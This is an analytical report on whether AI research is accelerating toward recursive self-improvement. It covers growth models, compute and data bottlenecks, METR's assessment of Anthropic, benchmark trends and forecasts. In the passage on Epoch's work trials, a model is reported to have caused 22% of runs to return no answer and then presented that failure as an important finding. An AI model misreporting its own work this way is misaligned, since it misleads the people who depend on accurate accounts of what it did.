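
A is the level of technology. For AI, this usually means the efficiency of the algorithms, so if a new method needs half the computing power to reach the same ability, A has doubled. R is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and it is usually below 1 because people working on the same problem at once duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. If φ is 1, a fixed number of researchers produces a constant growth rate. If φ is lower, because people find the easy ideas first, growth slows unless more researchers join.

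If AI does all the research, and its research effort rises in proportion to A, the formula becomes dA/dt ∝ A^(λ+φ). A then grows hyperbolically if λ + φ is above 1. The table shows how long successive doublings of A would take if the first took a year.

| λ + φ | First doubling | Second | Fifth | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 months | 13.8 months | 20.9 months | 41.8 months |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
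| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.4 months | 6.9 months | 3.4 months |

In the last case, the formula makes A infinite in less than eight years. In the first case, A keeps growing forever, but more and more slowly, even though AI does all the work. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues quote him and point out that an explosion need not follow.

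Diminishing returns don't rule out an explosion either. If φ is 0.5, each doubling of A would take a fixed team of human researchers about 1.4 times as long as the one before. But if λ is 0.7 and AI research effort keeps pace with A, λ + φ is 1.2 and progress accelerates. Sceptics therefore have to show that new ideas become harder to find faster than AI's ability to find them improves.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought argued in 2025 that better software alone could drive an explosion in AI progress. A company can improve its algorithms using the chips it already has, so the feedback loop would not have to wait for new factories. Davidson and Thomas Houlden later guessed that such an explosion had about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. Both guesses are for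 the period after AI has completely taken over AI research.

### Work that does not speed up

Complete automation is a strong assumption. If AI speeds up a share s of the work without limit and the rest stays at its old speed, the whole goes at most 1/(1 − s) times as fast. The limit is 2 if s is 50%, 10 if it is 90% and 100 if it is 99%. Instant coding would only double the speed of a project in which coding took half the time.

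A shortage of chips, as well as the pace of human work, could slow progress, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labour can substitute for computing power. One version of their model implied that it substitutes easily, which would make a software-driven explosion possible. The other implied that it hardly substitutes at all, in which case such an explosion would soon run short of chips.

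Some algorithms also help only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case where ability equals training compute, T, multiplied by the smaller of T and algorithm quality, A. If T stays at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles ability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further adds nothing. The real relationship is less strict, but Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past improvements in algorithms have helped large training runs most. Estimates from years when compute was growing may therefore exaggerate how much better algorithms can achieve without more compute.

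AI will probably help with some parts of AI research more than others, which could produce a spurt of growth that then stops. Suppose training involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. The first tenfold improvement cuts the total from 100 to 55, but the second cuts it only to 50.5. Other gains have a natural limit. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

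Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps someone pick apples. The robot clears the low branches, and the person still has to climb for the rest. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a task within AI's reach. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. But Anthropic had set the goal and the correctness tests in advance, and much of research is deciding what the goal should be.

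Training data could be another limit. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that AI can write many mathematical problems, keep those whose answers are confirmed correct, and use them to train its successor. This is much harder for work that nobody can check quickly. AI research might therefore speed up in the tasks that benchmarks cover while other abilities lag.

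But better models also earn more money, which pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues show that this second loop adds to the first, so the two together can pass the threshold even if neither does alone. The second loop is slower, though, because someone has to build the chip factories and power stations.

### How strong the loop is

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated what the loop would need to sustain itself, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each about tripled every year, so the researchers assumed that the two rise in proportion. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points would have to triple research effort, an increase of about 15% for each point.

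They then looked at Anthropic, whose models gained 16 points between February 2025, when AI was saving engineers little or no time, and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive by the spring of 2026. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded, so the loop had a little over half the strength it needed.

The fourfold figure is probably too high, and labour is only one input to research. If research as a whole had become 1.5 times as fast, the gain would be about 2.5% per point, and the loop would need to be six times stronger. But an average over the whole period hides any recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger, citing OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute running AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months.

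The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he calculates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He relies partly on OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without help 86% of the time. The longest tasks on which they succeeded 80% of the time would also take a person around 15 minutes, and that length had hardly changed by July. Naam would have expected about four hours, using a rule of thumb based on benchmark scores.

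He acknowledges that the two kinds of task differ, but the gap is large. If a project has twenty short steps and a model gets each one right 86% of the time, it completes all twenty without a mistake only 5% of the time, assuming it never corrects its own errors. A person who steps in when something goes wrong can rescue most of these projects. OpenAI's records are therefore good evidence that its research was far from fully automatic in July, but weaker evidence about how much AI was speeding it up.

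Running more copies may not make up for such weaknesses. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that large groups of agents finish many problems sooner, but that their gains diminish very quickly on harder problems. If so, λ in the formula would be low for copies of the same model. However, many people credit a large group of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Naam allows that conceptual breakthroughs are harder to judge.

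The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas observe that AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of it has cost more than the last. They conclude from their own model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely, but costs would also rise if companies were spending heavily to go faster, and the formula allows acceleration with φ well below 1. Garicano, Imas and Naam have a good case that the loop has so far been too weak to cause an explosion. They have less evidence on whether it will stay that way, because the AI models that do the research change every few months.

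### From eight times the code to twice the progress

The laboratories' own figures seem to contradict one another, mostly because they measure different stages of research. Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's new code by May. It also says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

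In July 2026, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what the eightfold rise implies for research. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI does nothing for the other half. In a standard economic model, their total output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Kwa found that this result hardly depends on how well code can substitute for other work. If it substitutes poorly, AI must have made coding enormously faster to produce so much code, which frees a lot of time for other work. A smaller speedup can produce the same amount of code if it substitutes well, because researchers shift their time into coding.

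By the bottleneck rule, if every piece of research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. The amount rose eightfold, so either the proportions are flexible or much of the new code is of little use. AI may also write more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, a very uncertain estimate. Correcting for that would lower Kwa's result to about 2. Kwa settled on about 2.5, and colleagues at METR disagree.

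AI progress speeds up less than researchers' output does, because experiments still need chips. Kwa cites an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the speed of progress depends on labour to the power 0.55 and on compute to the power 0.45. With the same chips, researchers who get 2.8 times as much done would make progress about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic could therefore say in April that AI was "well short" of doubling its overall pace while its staff reported that their own output had risen fourfold.

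METR has long distrusted such self-reports. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. From August to October, METR's researchers examined Anthropic's internal data instead, and also interviewed about 15 employees.

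METR published its conclusions on 5 November, and Zvi quotes them at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

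According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that about 80% of the current acceleration came from using AI, again with great uncertainty. The 80% is a share of the increase in speed, not of the research itself. If progress is running at twice the old rate, it would be running at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. AI would then be making research about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, close to the 1.8 that follows from Kwa's first calculation. The two estimates share few inputs, so their agreement is mildly reassuring.

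The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a much higher estimate from Anthropic's staff. Those using the best internal model thought they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI. With Greenblatt's exponent, that would make progress nearly four times as fast, well above METR's range. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into answering them.

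Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removals in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk showing other companies how to go faster. METR takes no payment for such work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though the companies give it access to their models.

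The public part of the evidence also has weaknesses. The index favours tasks with checkable answers, where AI improves fastest. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration. The result also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. Zvi concedes that, from the released models alone, someone could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept the same pace.

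*Iron Makes Iron*, a post by an OpenAI employee, mentions another objection, that Anthropic's growing capabilities seem to come from spending on compute that is growing even faster. METR's finding is only a partial answer, because it concerns training compute. Running thousands of AI agents also takes chips, as OpenAI's hundredfold increase suggests. The acceleration could therefore come from both AI and spending, if the company is buying research labour in the form of computing power.

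By contrast, iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind concluded in October that its AI research had not significantly accelerated overall, although AI wrote more than 75% of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person's edits, and people were still essential for choosing directions, designing experiments and working out why training had gone wrong. The company based this conclusion mainly on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists.

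DeepMind and METR differ more in their conclusions than in their measurements. DeepMind's internal index, built from 92 tests, rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. That is 1.3 times as fast, the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic. The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant, so there are too few data to distinguish a modest acceleration from none.

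| Figure | What it compares | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 12 times | Staff's guesses about their own productivity with and without AI, October 2026 | Anthropic staff polls, which METR reviewed |
| 8 times | Code merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 against 2024 | Anthropic |
| 4 times | Median guess of 130 research staff about their own output with and without AI, March 2026 | Anthropic |
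| About 2.5 times | A researcher's total output with and without coding agents | Kwa |
| 1.9 times | Growth of Anthropic's index since October 2025 against growth before | METR |
| 1.3 times, not significant | Growth of DeepMind's index since April 2026 against growth before | Google DeepMind |

The figures shrink as they get closer to measuring the final result, as the bottleneck rule would suggest. Even the last two are not strictly comparable, because they use different starting dates and tests, and METR's includes unreleased models. There may also be a real difference between the companies. DeepMind and METR also give different causes. DeepMind's latest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the company's trend, which DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing power, whereas METR attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI.

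### When augmentation would become an explosion

So far, AI has mostly helped the people who build it work faster. Anthropic's staff told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting them, with some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. McCandlish interprets the report to mean that AI cannot yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model. Naam notes that in Anthropic's own chart of its research tasks, AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of them but completed none entirely by itself.

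As long as people keep a fixed share of the work, better tools can speed up research only to a limit, though that limit may be very high. Anthropic argues that its researchers could end up spending most of their time on setting directions, which it puts at a single-digit percentage of the work. If that share is 5%, research could go up to 20 times as fast, which would fit ten years of progress into six months. Most people would call that sudden, and the sudden-arrival view would be largely right even without an explosion.

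An explosion requires the human share of the work to keep shrinking toward zero, and Anthropic has some early evidence on whether it will. The company took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. Because Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly, the test shows that Claude's judgement is improving but not that it is better than a researcher's.

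In another experiment, Anthropic gave agents an open problem about how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two researchers had closed 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring. The solution also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

Even full automation would not make progress self-sustaining if λ + φ were below 1, or if chips or data ran short. A doubling in the speed of progress would not show that the threshold had been passed either, because progress that depends on rapid growth in staff and chips is not yet sustaining itself, however much AI contributes. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates that staff at leading laboratories are growing two- to threefold a year, and the world's AI chips about 3.3-fold.

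The start of an explosion might also be hard to notice. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the loop like an epidemic, with a reproduction number that must exceed 1 for gains to grow from one round of development to the next. It concludes that a system could pass this point before any acceleration became visible. Suppose the first round brings a gain of 1 unit. If each later gain is 0.9 times the previous one, the total after three rounds is 2.7, and if the multiplier is 1.1, the total is 3.3. Measurements as uncertain as METR's could not distinguish these totals, but after twenty rounds the totals are about 9 and 57.

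A laboratory could get an earlier answer by giving successive models the same research problem, the same number of chips and no human help, then measuring how much each model improves the training of the next. If the gains shrank, the tools would still be approaching a limit, as Yudkowsky's compiler does. Augmentation would have turned into an explosion if the gains grew over several generations, on the kinds of research that people now direct.

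## Whether AI abilities have risen steadily or in jumps

AI companies only recently began to publish figures on their own acceleration, but public test results go back several years and cover many developers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds that progress sped up in 2024, before AI was doing much of the research. That year, companies released the first reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer.

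### Four measures and eight curves

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used four measures of ability. Two were its own Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that an AI system completes half the time. Epoch built the other two, one from several sets of mathematics problems and one from WeirdML, a test in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

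The models had not all answered the same mathematics questions, so Epoch used a standard method from educational testing to put them on one scale. Each model gets an ability θ, and each question gets a difficulty b and a number a for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones:

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty gets it right half the time.

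Epoch then fitted eight curves to each measure. In the table, y is ability, t is time, and the other letters stand for numbers Epoch adjusted to fit the data.

| Curve | Formula | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Progress at a constant rate |
| Separate lines for reasoning models and others | a + bt, fitted twice | A jump, a change of rate, or both |
| Line with at most one bend | a + bt, with b changing once | One change of rate, or none |
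| Line with a logarithmic term | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Very slight acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Ever faster acceleration |
| Hyperbolic | a + b ÷ (t₀ − t) | Infinite ability at time t₀ |

For time horizons, y is the logarithm of the task length, so a straight line means that horizons double at regular intervals. An exponential curve means that the doubling time keeps shrinking.

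A curve flexible enough to fit past data closely can still predict badly, so Epoch judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the earliest few results, compared it with all later results, then added one more result and repeated the process. The main score was the average error over the following six months. Modis's comparison of an exponential with a bell-shaped curve had no such test, which is one reason it settled little. Epoch also repeated the analysis with different selections of models, and dropped individual results to see whether the ranking of the curves changed.

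Progress on three of the four measures had clearly sped up compared with a single line starting in 2023. The two separate lines predicted best across those three measures. Reasoning models jumped above the earlier trend and then improved two to three times as fast. But several accelerating curves predicted individual measures about as well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

It also could not isolate the cause, because over the same few months companies gave models more computing power for each answer and made much heavier use of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts.

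WeirdML results showed no acceleration, and a single line fitted them best. The test allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that companies had not trained models for such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably.

The three measures on which progress sped up mostly test programming and mathematics. Companies have worked hardest on these subjects, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Epoch therefore does not extend its finding to work that is hard to check.

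### Longer tasks

To calculate a time horizon, METR times skilled people on each task, then fits an S-shaped curve to a model's success on tasks of different lengths. The horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. In January 2026, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024 (METR, 2026).

A forum post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted that this faster pace would end in 2026 or 2027. Reinforcement learning had started as a small part of the cost of training, so companies could increase spending on it quickly at first but not for long. The slowdown had not come by November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The best public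 models reached 27 hours, up from about one hour in March 2025. Those two figures imply a doubling time of 4.2 months, but they are not directly comparable because METR had changed the tasks in between.

METR needed new tasks because models were succeeding on most of the old ones, a problem Cotra (2026) describes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January, Cotra had predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and by March Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative. But the 95% confidence interval for METR's estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had so few tasks long enough for the model to fail. In November, METR found a horizon of 27 hours on harder tasks, close to Cotra's original forecast.

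Small choices in the analysis also matter more when models can complete nearly all of a test's tasks. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20% but hardly changed those for older models. A faulty method could therefore have made progress look faster than it was.

Long tasks take a lot of labor to calibrate. In the January version, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work.

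The November tasks test whether a model can finish a long, well-defined job whose result a computer can check. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimization. Models did much worse on the more open-ended work that METR also added. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These open-ended tasks reveal a weakness but do not give a horizon in hours, because a horizon requires a clear line between success and failure.

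Critics have long objected that METR's tasks are unlike real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists differences that METR acknowledges. The tasks rarely involve other people, scarce resources or penalties for mistakes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks. The people METR times are also new to each project, and someone who knows it well might finish much sooner.

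Witkin concludes that the measurements are almost no help in judging whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. They are certainly a poor guide to how long a job a model can handle today. But unrealistic tasks can still show whether progress has sped up or slowed down, as long as they stay unrealistic in the same way. The greater danger is that companies may increasingly be training their models on work that resembles the tests, which would make the measured trend too steep.

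### How a steady trend can look sudden

Suppose horizons double every 3.6 months, and an employer wants a machine to do a job that takes a person 40 hours. Suppose also that each doubling doubles the ratio of successes to failures.

| Months | Horizon | Share of attempts that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 hours | 11% |
| 3.6 | 10 hours | 20% |
| 7.2 | 20 hours | 33% |
| 10.8 | 40 hours | 50% |
| 14.4 | 80 hours | 67% |
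| 18.0 | 160 hours | 80% |
| 21.6 | 320 hours | 89% |

The horizon doubles six times at a constant pace over about 22 months, going from one-eighth of the job's length to eight times its length, and success goes from rare to usual. But an employer who needs the machine to succeed four times in five would find it inadequate for a year and a half and then adopt it. Aeroplanes similarly improved for sixteen years before they affected the record for crossing the Atlantic.

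FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, changed this way even faster. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best model solved about 5% of the problems in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a revised version in September 2026 (rounded to 98% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*). The odds of success rose from 1 in 19 to about 40 to 1, which is between nine and ten doublings in 14 months. If the odds had doubled at a constant rate, the score would have risen from 20% to 80% in just under six months, which someone who looked only at the scores could easily mistake for a breakthrough.

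The Remote Labor Index is a better test of whether AI is improving outside programming and mathematics. It gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as design and animation, and people judge whether a client would accept the result as at least as good as a professional's. Mazeika and colleagues found in *Remote Labor Index* (2025) that the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

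That change is about five doublings of the odds in just over a year. It is slower than on FrontierMath but faster than in the table, and it weakens the case that recent progress is confined to work a computer can check. But the index has only a year of results, so it cannot show whether progress on this kind of work has accelerated. The latest rise may include a small jump, since Anthropic gives only about 21% for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. The difference is about 1.4 doublings, or roughly four months of progress at the average rate, but it appeared in about two.

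Games show the same pattern. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90% of games at the basic difficulty.

The size of a leap also depends on the test used. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, so neither test can measure much further improvement. On OSWorld 2.0, which measures how well a model operates a computer, OpenAI reports a modest gain over the previous model, from 65.7% to 72.6%, though Astra also took only about half as long.

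Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI has a scale on which each extra point means the same amount of extra ability, the way each extra degree Celsius means the same amount of extra heat. Test scores can usually show which of two models is better, but not how much better.

The objection is strong against statements like "this model was twice as big an advance as the last". It is weaker against the finding that progress sped up in 2024, because the speed-up appears on several scales with different units. But the three measures share many of the same kinds of question, so they might all be distorted in the same way. Time horizons at least use hours, which people understand, although going from one hour to two may not be as hard as going from 100 to 200.

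### Work that has to be good enough to use

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an October trial of six models on 11 tasks, including graphic design and planning research. The graders used the standards they apply to employees, and a model had to meet all of them before Epoch would hand over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the standards on average.

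An automatic check could easily miss some of the failures. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was studying. Fable 5.1, given many examples of Epoch's style, produced a chart too cluttered to read easily.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the trial with newer models in November. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, while Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's Capabilities Index. In the research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

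Epoch's trial is the strongest evidence here against the idea that AI is about to take over whole jobs, but its score of zero tasks exaggerates how far away that is. Epoch had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a trial drops the tasks that models master, its score will stay at zero even as they master more of them.

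The all-or-nothing standard also hides progress. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently of the others. If it has a 65% chance of meeting each requirement, it meets all ten in about 1% of attempts. At 82% per requirement, it meets all ten in 14% of attempts, at 95% in 60%, and at 98% in 82%. Real requirements differ in difficulty, and Hong and colleagues warn that models may have met the easy ones first, so the last few percentage points could take much longer to gain than the rest. But if the average keeps rising, models could become usable for several tasks within a short time, after a long period in which they were usable for none.

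OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which draws on records of the company's own research tasks, estimates that its agents' success rate without help rose from 23% to 46% between March and October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

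A rough version of METR's calculation, using the midpoint of each range of task lengths, puts OpenAI's 50% horizon (the task length at which agents succeed half the time) at about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That would be a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. On these figures, agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

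The choice of success rate helps explain why people looking at similar data disagree so sharply. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses an 80% standard and calculates that estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 times too long for real work at OpenAI and 41 times too long at Google, where the horizon is about 9 minutes. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls 50% a low bar. They are right that a system that succeeds half the time cannot replace a person where mistakes are serious or hard to notice. But a programmer who can run the code, see that it fails and ask for another attempt gets far more out of the same system.

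### A change of rate with a small jump

AI Impacts counts a jump as substantial only if it equals at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. When time horizons doubled every seven months, that meant about 17 doublings, or growth of about 145,000-fold. If the previous model could do one-minute tasks, the next would have had to do tasks that take a person more than a year of full-time work.

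Nothing in the record comes close to a jump of ten years' progress at the earlier rate. Even if METR had taken no measurements between early 2024 and November 2026, the apparent jump would be only about 2.7 years. At 3.6 months per doubling, those 34 months contain a little over nine doublings, which would have taken about five and a half years at the old rate, or about 2.7 years longer than they did. AI therefore fits the historical pattern in which large jumps are uncommon, though partly because a field that is already advancing quickly needs an enormous leap to move ten years ahead of its previous trend.

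A change of rate describes the data better. The faster pace has lasted almost three years, and Epoch found it on measures that use different units. Epoch's best model also includes a jump when reasoning models appeared, which fits Grace's observation that jumps and sharp changes in the rate of progress often occur together.

One could still read the evidence as mostly a jump. In the discussion of *METR Time Horizons*, a commenter pointed out that horizons at 80% success had risen quickly with the first reasoning models and then seemed to return to their earlier rate of growth. On that reading, reinforcement learning raised horizons once but did not permanently speed up their growth. In the spring of 2026, Todd proposed a test in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about an hour. If Claude Mythos Preview, released two months later, was as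 far ahead as Anthropic's own index suggested, Todd expected its horizon to be about six hours.

Naam gives METR's eventual figure as four hours. That was less than Todd predicted but still two doublings in two months, which is hard to reconcile with a return to the earlier growth rate. Todd also cautioned that Mythos Preview was a single data point and that its lead might have come from an unusually large training run, which Anthropic could not repeat at the same rate.

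METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic's pace nearly doubled, which would be a second, more recent change of rate. But the evidence comes mainly from three internal models, which Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* are better than any the public has seen.

Time horizons for public models do not yet show the same acceleration. METR's estimate of the doubling time for models since 2024 was about three months in January and 3.6 months in November. The tasks changed, so the small increase means little, but the doubling time has not been shrinking as it would on an exponential or hyperbolic curve in Epoch's list. The simplest account for released models is that the growth rate changed once, in 2024, and has been steady since. If Anthropic's faster progress is real and general, the doubling time for public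 models should fall clearly below three months once the company releases models as good as its current unreleased ones.

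## What forecasters conclude

On 5 November 2026, METR published its finding that Anthropic was improving its models nearly twice as fast as before. Five days later, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project expected AI research to be fully automated in 2027; he had previously expected this around 2030. Other forecasters had much less reason to change their forecasts, because they study how societies absorb new technology, and METR's finding is only about one company's rate of progress.

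### Forecasts from the spread of electricity

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call AI normal in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal. They say such technologies can transform society, but expect this to take decades because invention, application and adoption each have their own speed limits. They call this their median outcome and attach no probabilities.

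Their main precedent is the electrification of factories. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old shafts and belts, which saved little. The large gains came when they laid out the whole factory around the production line and changed how people worked. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, this took about 40 years. Steam's gains took even longer. The IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that they came only after 1830, some sixty years after James Watt patented his improved engine. This was partly because gains in a small part of the economy add little to the total. If steam-powered trades make up 2% of an economy and become 10% more productive in a year, the whole economy gains only 0.2%.

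In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor answer the objection that people are adopting AI faster than any earlier technology. A company can now offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but that doesn't mean those people use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT got its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. Use of these models rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches between models automatically. That quick rise weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow adoption more for individual users than for institutions, because reorganizing a hospital or a court is harder than adding automatic switching to a chatbot.

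"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts that AI's effects will be slow even if its abilities advance quickly. The paper therefore tells readers not to treat a disappointing model as support for its framework, or a breakthrough as evidence against it. This is consistent, but it means few observations could prove the framework wrong soon. The paper also predicts that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. These two predictions are easier to test.

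They also acknowledge that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Narayanan (2026) gives this exception more prominence in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defending the framework "unless and until" there is such a discontinuity, but still holds that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor list an August 2026 essay that reports from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

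The reply *ai is not normal technology* grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The reasoning is sound, since most people who expect an intelligence explosion also expect a slow start.

### Forecasts from the speed of AI research

The AI Futures Project bases its forecasts mainly on what is happening inside one company. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development, a company would rather have AI researchers and no people than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. In August, even the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given only a 50% chance of reaching the first milestone before 2029.

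They reached the new date in several ways.

| What they extend | Date for fully automated AI research |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing which research to do, at its recent rate of improvement | July or September 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The growing effect of each extra point of AI ability on research speed | July or December 2027 |
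| A simple model by Tom Davidson, if software alone can drive an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's own model, using only the simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement is less impressive than it looks because most of the methods draw on evidence from Anthropic, and an error in that evidence would shift several dates together. Google DeepMind's figures show a much smaller acceleration and would give later dates.

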